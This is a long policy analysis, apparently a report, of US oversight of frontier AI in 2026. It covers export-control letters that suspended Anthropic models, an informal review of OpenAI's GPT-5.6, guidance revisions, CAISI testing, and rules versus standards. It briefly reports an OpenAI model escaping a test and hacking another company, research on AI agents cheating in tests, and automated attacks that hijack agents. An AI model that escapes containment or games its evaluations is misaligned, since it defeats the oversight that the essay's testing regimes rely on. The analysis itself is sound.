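Companies usually challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the exemption for export controls also rules out judicial review under that act. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, though the argument about exceeding powers is difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers by putting it on a restricted list. A federal appeals court required the company to show a clear violation of the statute and refused to suspend the listing.

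Anthropic didn't sue over the June letter, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. On June 23, the American company, which has developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that no export classification covers access to AI models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The case was fairly promising because it concerned the limits of the statute and didn't require a judge to assess how dangerous the model was.

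Legion dropped its suit after the department lifted the controls, so no judge ruled on it, as Legion's lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion might not have got a ruling even if it had continued. In an earlier dispute, the State Department had been refusing a company's applications to export defence items, but ended that policy while the case was on appeal. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a ruling, but Legion did not test whether its case qualified.

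An is-informed letter can therefore achieve its purpose and cease to apply before a court considers it. The company that receives one also has little reason to sue. HSF Kramer concluded from Anthropic's experience that negotiation may be faster and more effective than a lawsuit. That is sensible advice for a single company, but if every company follows it, the limits of the department's power will stay unclear.

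### The request to OpenAI

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners. The government had approved each partner by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). A source told CNN that the White House had asked for the limit because of the model's advanced capabilities (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, 2026). In a memo to employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described officials approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).

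OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. The company accepted the limit as the quickest way to a wide release.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Officials paid attention to the model's skills in biology and coding as well as hacking, according to Quartz (2026). The informal review was therefore broader than the June order, which covers only cyber capabilities. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. Altman called the process "very productive" on television, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported.

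The request had no legal force. Officials don't appear to have cited a statute, and the June order gave them no licensing power, so OpenAI could have refused. But Commerce had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier, and officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as those. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary any review can be under these conditions. A company in OpenAI's position would have to weigh a delay of a few weeks against the chance of receiving its own 90-minute deadline after launch.

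The arrangement gave OpenAI less protection than a formal order would have. Lutnick's letter cited its legal basis, so Legion could dispute that basis. But a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in late June had no order to challenge, and the White House could deny having made any decision.

### Who lost access, and for how long

The dates make it possible to count the days that each group waited:

| Group | Model | Period | Days |
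|---|---|---|---|
| General public, worldwide | Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 | 19 |
| Selected US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | June 12 to June 26 | 14 |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 | June 12 to June 26 | 14 |
| General public, after the limited release | GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 | 13 |

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They had had it for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and users could go back to older models. A milder inconvenience continued after July 1, because the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could comply with a similar order without shutting everyone out.

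Foreign governments and companies fared worse. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost access within days. All the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26 were American. On June 30 Anthropic was still discussing with officials how to restore access for the other Glasswing members, in the United States and abroad, some of which had been using the model to find flaws in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight".

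The ad hoc review delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days, less than half the 30-day maximum under the June order's voluntary framework, and about 20 partners were already using the model during that time. Companies might reasonably prefer a short improvised review to a longer one with clear rules, but OpenAI couldn't have known on June 26 that the review would take only 13 days.

### The criticisms

Critics objected first that the government had no published standard. When Anthropic switched off its models, other developers couldn't tell what finding about their own safeguards would lead to the same result. The Just Security analysis suggested that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps a company must take, and how likely other models are to have similar weaknesses. The House members asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

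Five Democratic senators raised this issue again on August 3, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but asked how a company could present technical evidence, how long a decision should take, and how the company could appeal. In June Anthropic had no written rules on any of these points and could only negotiate.

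A more serious accusation is that the government treated Anthropic unequally. Anthropic later reported that at least eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. All of them stayed on the market, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable capabilities. Anthropic was also in a legal battle with the Department of War, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its AI. War Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, which made it harder to believe that they were unrelated to the dispute.

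The request to OpenAI weakens the claim that officials were singling out one company. They also restricted the next model of similar strength, and did so before its launch, when a restriction causes less disruption. If Anthropic refused a voluntary fix, as Sacks says, that could also explain why it received a letter and OpenAI a request, but not why GPT-5.5 remained available. Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and had an interest in the result, so an independent check by CAISI would have been useful. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the original letter is harder to justify.

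The senators were most worried about customers. A hospital or bank that builds a system around an American model has to consider that the government may remove the model without notice. The senators warned that buyers would protect themselves by choosing Chinese models, and reported that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension. This is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons, but buyers do have the incentive the senators describe. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, also called the policy volatile and bad for investors.

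In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Justin Hendrix traced part of the problem to 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and discarded the plan to collect companies' red-team results. That plan was meant to bring this kind of risk to the government's attention. In June 2026, officials instead learned of the weakness from Amazon, two days after Fable 5's release.

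### Could anything else have been fast enough?

The government defends its action mainly on grounds of danger and speed. Sacks said the weakness offered a way to operate "a cyber weapon" and that the export controls were a reluctant last resort. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said the department had resolved the matter "in just two weeks".

On June 11, officials had a warning from a credible source about a weakness in a model already available worldwide. They couldn't yet know whether the weakness was trivial or a sign of something worse. Suspending access over an exaggerated warning would deprive users of a new product for a few weeks, while waiting when the warning was right might let attackers into a power grid. Most people would accept some false alarms to prevent such a breach.

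No slower process would have helped that week, because the voluntary framework had not been written and notice-and-comment rulemaking would have taken years. Even the Just Security analysis, which criticizes the letter, concedes that without broader safety rules Commerce may have had no option except one-off private directives. Some of the blame therefore belongs to Congress, and some to the White House for its earlier decisions.

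The need for speed explains the department's approach on the first day better than over the next seventeen. Once Fable 5 was shut off, the department could have published its reasons and the conditions for bringing the model back, with any sensitive details removed. It could also have turned the letter into a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category in the export regulations, meant for items that don't yet have their own classification, to tell all developers what concerns the department. A general export rule takes longer to draft than a letter, but it doesn't have to wait for public comment either, since it can be issued as an interim final rule, as the November chip rule was.

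Better preparation might have made the letter unnecessary. One person familiar with the situation told Axios that officials might have avoided export controls if the government and industry had already agreed on how to judge the severity of a weakness in a model's safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun to draft such a scale. Anthropic's proposal scores each weakness on four questions:

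- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, the weakness in June would have scored close to zero on the first question. Officials who accepted that score could have asked for a fix and left the model running. Developers would benefit from a lenient scale, so the government would need its own experts to check the scores, and it has few. CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for the tasks in Trump's AI action plan.

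A letter also works only against a company that still controls its model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers the company controlled. Forrest (2026) points out in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that action after release may fail for open models.

Some legislators want the government to keep acting quickly, but on a proper legal basis. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They introduced it after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company. Anthropic itself had argued on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process.

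### Requests after June

Officials continued to intervene after both models were available again. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models before general release, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

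In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until American officials had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) identifies the testers as the AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. Chatham House had warned in July that excluding foreign safety institutes would weaken the evidence about what these models can do. If the institute has to wait, it will also have less time to find flaws before a release.

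No second is-informed letter about an AI model seems to have become public by early December 2026. But the department sends these letters in confidence, and the public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it. A company that received one for an unreleased model would have no customers to notify and could just postpone the launch.

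## Revising guidance while it is in force

Unlike an is-informed letter, which binds one company until the Commerce Department withdraws it, guidance applies to a whole field and usually has no end date. An agency therefore has to keep revising it as AI improves or let it go out of date. Guidance is easier to revise than a statute or a regulation because the agency doesn't need a vote in Congress and usually doesn't need to take public comments. In principle, officials can repeatedly measure what the newest models can do, redraft whatever no longer fits, publish the new version, and give everyone time to adjust.

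In the US government these steps fall to different bodies:

| Step | Who does it | Time in a recent case | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the models | CAISI with partner agencies, and the NSA for classified cyber tests | Under two weeks (GPT-5.6) | Few staff, and access that depends on the developer |
| Compare the results with the text | No agency in particular | Unknown | Nobody has a deadline |
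| Redraft | The agency that wrote the text | 70 days (OMB's AI memo) to more than eight months (NIST's framework) | Waiting for political instructions, then for staff |
| Publish | The same agency | About six weeks if it invites comments on a draft (NIST's cyber profile) | Clearance by the White House and other agencies |
| Adjust | Agencies and companies | 180 days (CISA's directive) to a year (OMB's AI memo) | Old software and existing contracts |

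Two weeks of testing, 70 days of drafting and 180 days of adjustment add up to almost nine months, even without a comment period. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release three or four new versions of its main model in that time.

The second step is the weakest. Some texts have a date for their next review, but no public document requires an official to check, after each round of tests, whether the results have made existing guidance wrong. Revisions therefore tend to begin for other reasons, as three recent ones show.

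### OMB's memo on the government's own AI

OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, as Biden's order required. It told agencies how to manage "rights-impacting" AI, such as software that helps decide who receives a public benefit, and "safety-impacting" AI, such as systems that help run dams or power grids. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to test these systems and assess their effects. They had to stop using any system that they had not tested and assessed by then, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

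Trump ordered a revision on January 23, 2025, so that the memo would fit his policy of American AI dominance, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). He gave OMB 60 days. Its director, Russell Vought, signed the replacement, M-25-21, on April 3, 70 days after the order.

The new memo, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merges the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies must still follow minimum safety practices for these systems and stop using any whose risks they can't adequately reduce. FedScoop found the new category similar to the old "rights-impacting" one. The emphasis changed more. Each agency keeps its chief AI officer, a post the Biden administration created, but the law firm Mintz (2025) points out that these officers now have to concentrate on removing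 barriers to AI. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the core requirements had survived "on paper" but that it was not yet clear how faithfully agencies would carry them out.

The timing did more harm than the new wording. The 2024 safety practices had been required for only 123 days when OMB replaced the memo, and the new one gave agencies another year, until April 2026. So in the two years after the first memo, every agency was supposed to have the full set of practices in place for about four months. Many agencies presumably kept what they had already built, since the requirements were so similar, but agencies that had delayed got an extra sixteen months beyond the original deadline.

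OMB rewrote the memo because the president changed, and nothing suggests that new evidence about AI prompted it. The memo regulates how agencies use AI and hardly depends on what the models can do, so OMB could have left it alone for years. The AI in Government Act of 2020 sets a slower timetable for revisions, requiring OMB to update the memo every two years, so the next version is due by April 2027.

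### NIST's framework and its profiles

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after about eighteen months of work. According to the document, the process included a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, and describes what a careful organisation would do under each.

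NIST calls the framework a "living document". It gave the text a version number so that readers could follow the changes, and promised a formal review with outside experts by 2028. NIST has updated it mostly by publishing separate profiles, which apply a general framework to a particular technology or problem. The first major one was the generative AI profile of July 2024. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a second, the Cyber AI Profile, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attackers who use AI. It held a workshop on the draft the following January and took comments until the end of that month (NIST 2025). This profile is attached to NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, so a company that wants all of NIST's advice on AI now has to consult both frameworks.

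Profiles let NIST deal with a new danger without reopening the framework's main text, which took eighteen months to negotiate. That text has changed much more slowly. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Eight months later, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework among its future projects in slides for its advisory committee, even though the deletions seem to require little editing. NIST hasn't explained the delay, but it may be working on a larger rewrite.

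Version 1.0 predates GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It remains more useful than its age might suggest, because general advice such as deciding who is accountable for a system applies to any model. But because the advice is so general, a developer can follow it closely and still not know whether its newest model could help someone attack a hospital.

### CISA's directive on software flaws

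CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, using only eight of the 30 days that the June 2026 order allowed it for new directives and guidance. The directive tells agencies how quickly to fix flaws in their software. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), such directives are compulsory for civilian federal agencies under a statute on information security. For everyone else, this one is a recommendation.

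The directive took the place of two older ones. In 2019 CISA had given agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet. In 2021 it created a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using, and normally allowed two weeks for each new entry. Under the 2026 directive an agency asks four questions about each flaw:

- Can the public reach the affected system over the internet?
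- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

An agency must fix a flaw that is bad on all four counts within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. Less dangerous flaws can wait. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

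Part of the reason was AI, which CISA (2026) warned may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on systems that haven't installed it. Defenders were already falling behind. Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop show that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days.

CISA must have started drafting the directive before Trump signed the order, so the eight days understate how long it took to write. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency had discussed the new deadlines with several others beforehand. Carrying out the directive takes longer. Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and have until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the repair deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep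 to three days. The law firm Wiley called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA also has less capacity to help agencies that struggle, since it was still rebuilding after staff cuts in October, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026).

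Of the three revisions, this one is closest to how the loop is supposed to work, because officials saw the technology changing and shortened a deadline in response. CISA also made the next revision easier by putting the duties in the directive and the details in separate implementation guidance. Wiley reports that CISA intends to update that guidance on a rolling basis.

### When guidance binds companies anyway

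The CISA directive places no legal duty on private companies, but it soon changed what some of them had to do. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, had planned to make new rules on software flaws compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after the directive came out, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to December 7, 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until March 7, 2027 if they follow a corrective plan. After that they lose their certification, and with it their federal customers.

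FedRAMP could move this quickly because the rules were nearly finished. It had first proposed them in August 2025 and tested them with providers from February to May 2026. A late addition requires providers to assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that attackers can exploit any flaw automatically. The rule is designed to last, because this assumption becomes more accurate as AI improves, whereas a list of the attacks that AI can automate would need constant revision.

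Guidance can also become binding without a government contract. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, expects that regulators and plaintiffs may treat NIST's voluntary Cyber AI Profile as the standard of reasonable care. State legislatures can also give federal guidance legal effect by referring to it in their laws. Texas, for example, gives companies a defence under its AI law if they find a violation through their own review and substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile. When NIST revises the profile, the requirements for that defence therefore change without a vote by Texas legislators.

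A court may treat a guidance document as a binding rule if officials use it like one. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside Environmental Protection Agency guidance on how industrial plants should monitor their emissions because the agency had issued it without notice and comment. The agency had described the guidance as non-binding, but officials acted as though it settled what permits had to contain. An AI agency that refused to deal with any developer who ignored its "voluntary" testing guide would run a similar risk.

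### What the courts require when an agency changes its mind

An agency can rewrite genuine guidance without asking for public comments. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads the law, and general statements of policy from the comment requirement. For years, the federal appeals court in Washington still required agencies to take comments before reversing a settled interpretation. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The case concerned the Labor Department's 2006 advice that typical mortgage-loan officers had no right to overtime pay, which the department withdrew in 2010 without consulting the public. The justices held unanimously that an agency that can issue an interpretation without taking comments can also change it without taking them.

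An agency that changes its guidance must explain why. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) arose when the Federal Communications Commission, which had long tolerated isolated swear words on live television, began to treat them as indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change, holding that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old. The agency owes a fuller explanation when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict earlier ones, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. Both situations will be common in AI. For example, if an agency described a type of safeguard as adequate and testers later defeated it, the agency would have to explain what it has learned.

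*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows that a court can set aside a change in guidance when officials fail to consider the people who rely on it. In 2012 the department used a memo to protect some people who came to the country as children from deportation. In 2017, when about 700,000 people were in the programme, it used another memo to end it. The Supreme Court agreed that the department could end the programme but set the decision aside because officials had not considered how far people had built their lives around it or whether to keep part of it. The Court also disregarded a fuller set of reasons that a new secretary gave nine months later.

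Meeting these duties would take an AI agency weeks, not years. Suppose CAISI recommended one way to test for biological risks, several developers built laboratories around it, and CAISI then wanted to recommend a different one. If the change were open to challenge in court, a few pages on the new evidence, the developers' costs and a possible transition period would probably be enough. CAISI would have to include them in the decision itself, because a court won't accept them afterwards.

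These duties barely apply to the AI guidance described here. A court can enforce them only if the guidance has legal consequences for the person suing. Vought wrote that OMB's memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and NIST's framework is voluntary. Export controls matter more to developers, but Congress exempted them from this kind of court review. In most other fields, Anthropic could have argued under *Fox* that the Commerce Department had abandoned its old advice on remote use of software without acknowledging the change.

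### CAISI's agreements and its capacity to test

Revising guidance to follow the evidence depends on having that evidence, and for unclassified tests it comes mainly from CAISI. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, but its task is much the same. It leads unclassified tests of AI systems and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

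CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so it depends on agreements with them. The three agreements it announced in May 2026 cover testing before release and assessment afterwards. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit instructions from the commerce secretary, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

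Developers waive their terms of service so that CAISI's testers can try to break a model's safeguards, which ordinary users aren't allowed to do. They also supply versions with few or no safeguards, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported in May. Testing both versions lets officials assess what the model can do separately from how well its safeguards stop people from using that ability. In return for this access, CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence.

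CAISI also draws on outside expertise. It chairs the TRAINS task force, which includes specialists from the NSA, CISA, the Department of War, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. METR, RAND and several universities give it access to private benchmarks. CAISI automates some tests. One system generates attacks on an AI agent, keeps the most successful ones and creates variations of them. It measures how much effort it takes to hijack a model, which is more informative than a pass or fail result.

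The center is tiny. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Other accounts put it at $15 million. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften the center's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money, which it needs.

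### The halted reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed his order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House was reining in CAISI because of national security concerns. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who had told the center to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI already did.

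CAISI still publishes testing methods and reports on foreign competitors. NIST's list of the center's releases includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, that came out in June and August. It also includes draft guidelines on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". But public information about how American models perform has become scarce, even though most US guidance is for those models.

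Secrecy damages nearly every later step of the loop, even though the order lets officials share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". There is still a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a power company's network would help attackers, and developers might not hand over unprotected models if they expected every failure to be in the news.

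Suppose CAISI finds that a widely used safeguard fails against a new kind of attack. It tells the developer, who repairs the safeguard, but other developers with the same weakness aren't told. Shared weaknesses are a realistic worry, since according to Anthropic, other models could reproduce the result that led to Fable 5's suspension. The staff who write NIST's guidance may know about the problem through the task force, but they can't cite it in a public draft, so commenters can't judge whether the new advice is justified. A hospital choosing between two models can't take the finding into account either.

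Mistakes also last longer when CAISI doesn't publish its reports, because outside researchers often notice when testers choose a poor benchmark or give a model the wrong tools. CAISI has worked on problems with testing itself. It published research on how AI agents cheat in tests and then, in early 2026, drafted guidelines on making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. Without its reports, the public has to rely on developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from testers they choose.

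Some of the objections came from Trump's own party. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26 to ask that CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The second argument seems to have been more persuasive, given which reports have continued.

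The White House has also kept other parts of the process closed. After a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project reached an agreement with the administration in September over documents about the voluntary testing framework. Cairncross's office later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

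Publishing a summary would avoid most of the danger. CAISI could name the model and the type of risk, state whether the safeguards worked, and leave out the method of attack. Its predecessor did something similar in late 2024, when it published the results of pre-release tests that it and the UK's AI Security Institute had run on American models.

### China's interim measures

China, by contrast, has a short binding rule and technical standards that officials can change without amending the rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and took comments for a month. In July, it and six other agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15. The agencies had softened several of the draft's demands. For example, the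 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final rule asks companies to take effective measures to make it more accurate.

The measures apply to services offered to the public in China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. The measures contain no pass mark, so a national standards committee set one in February 2024. It told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. In April 2025, without needing to amend the measures, the government issued a national standard on the same subject, which took effect that November.

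China's process was no faster than the American revisions. Fourteen months passed between the committee's document and the national standard, and another six before the standard took effect. China's advantage is that its regulator receives test results with each new service, because a company can't launch a public chatbot without submitting them, whereas CAISI has to wait for a developer to cooperate. The standards are formally voluntary, but a company that ignored them would be unlikely to pass the assessment, so they are binding in much the same way as FedRAMP's rules.

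A Chinese developer can look up the pass marks for the Chinese tests before it starts training, but an American developer preparing for the review that Trump's order set up can't look up even the procedure. American officials would still have little reason to copy the Chinese questions. The first category of risk in the 2024 document is content that violates "core socialist values", and much of the testing checks whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects. A model could pass easily and still be very good at writing malicious software.

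## Stable rules and adaptive oversight compared

China's published pass marks are an example of a stable rule, a requirement that stays fixed until officials change it by a known procedure. The American review framework is closer to adaptive oversight, in which officials change the requirements as evidence about the technology comes in. Developers benefit from knowing the test in advance, but a fixed test may become outdated as the dangers change. Lawyers and economists debated this choice long before frontier models existed, and much of their work applies to AI.

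### When to settle the details

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice mainly as a question of timing. Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Rules take more effort to write because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, while standards take more effort to apply because drivers, police officers and judges have to work it out each time. So a rule is usually the better choice when the same situation will come up often.

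Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detailed AI testing rule costs 100 units to write and 1 unit to apply to each model, while a general duty to test "adequately" costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. The two cost the same after 20 models. Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months, or 24 a year at that rate, so a rule that lasts a year would be slightly cheaper than the general duty (124 units against 140). If officials have to rewrite the rule every six months, each version covers only 12 models and the general duty is cheaper (80 against 112), so fast change favours standards even when the rules are well written.

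Kaplow also separates timing from detail. Much of what people complain about in rules, that they cover too much or too little, comes from their simplicity. A compute threshold is crude because it is a single number. Officials could make it more accurate by adding tests and exceptions, but they would then have more to keep current.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology's course early on, but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car worried most about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct,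 because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

By that test, the August framework should put open-weight models first, because nobody can recall them after release. Instead, it reportedly leaves them out and covers closed models, which a company can switch off within hours.

### The case for stable rules

A frontier developer books computing power, hires testers and secures its buildings months before it has a model to release, and it can build a published requirement into those plans. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) replies that only a handful of companies build frontier systems and that companies worth billions can handle some regulatory uncertainty. That is true of Google and OpenAI, but less true of a hospital that buys their models or of the smaller developers who had no chance to comment on the framework. A company can't plan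 for a letter with a 90-minute deadline, but if it knows officials will review a threshold every March, using named tests, it can plan almost as well as it could under a permanent threshold.

Published rules also make it harder for officials to reward friends and punish critics. *The New Jawboning* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) describes how the Trump administration's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed complaints against advertising agencies over where they placed advertisements, and sent warning letters to Apple and the major credit-card networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) threatened broadcasters it licenses. Officials who use their powers this way could easily misuse a secret threshold for AI models.

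Officials could also misuse a published standard by enforcing it against some companies and not others. But a company could then point to a competitor that had done the same thing and gone unpunished. When Anthropic reported that eight other models could reproduce the result that led to Fable 5's suspension, it had no published standard to hold the government to.

Courts also need a written rule to review. In 2004 the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, told internet providers in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the right to use any application. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls, and settled for a "voluntary" payment of $15,000. The company never admitted that the FCC had any authority in the matter, as Brito (2014) recounts in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*. In 2010, years after Madison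 River had paid, a federal appeals court held in a case about the cable company Comcast that the FCC lacked jurisdiction to enforce such a policy.

An agency can normally keep applying a rule during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, so court review need not delay action, even though a lawsuit over an AI threshold would probably outlast several generations of models. The usual objection to court review is that it is slow, but a bigger limitation is that courts have little power over export controls, however clearly the Commerce Department writes them.

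A government also needs companies to believe its promises. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards for testing is trusting officials not to use the results to stop the launch. Officials may make that promise sincerely and still be tempted to break it if they see something alarming. Developers can foresee this, and the more they worry, the less they will share. Frequent rule changes also give people a reason to delay compliance. When OMB replaced its memo on government AI in 2025, agencies that had put off the required work got sixteen more months to do it, with no benefit for those that had met the original deadline.

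A new president can revoke any executive order, so even an order that looks stable may not be a reliable basis for a ten-year compliance plan. This risk matters less for short commitments, such as returning a model within 30 days or keeping its test results confidential for a year, which have some value even late in a president's term.

### The case for adaptation

Fixed rules can miss new risks. The June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities, but officials who examined GPT-5.6 a few weeks later also considered biological risks. They could do so because their review was informal. A binding rule limited to the order's definition would have required them to ignore a danger they already knew about.

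Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that writing new rules for each technology is a mistake. He finds that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, breakthroughs have led to wonder, then fear, then laws that are brittle, protect established companies and displace older legal principles. General law, such as liability for negligence or fraud, applies to new products without amendment. It works well when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for it. But no developer could pay for a pandemic or a long failure of the power grid, and compensation would arrive too late for most of the victims. For risks of that size, a government needs some requirements in advance, even though they will become outdated.

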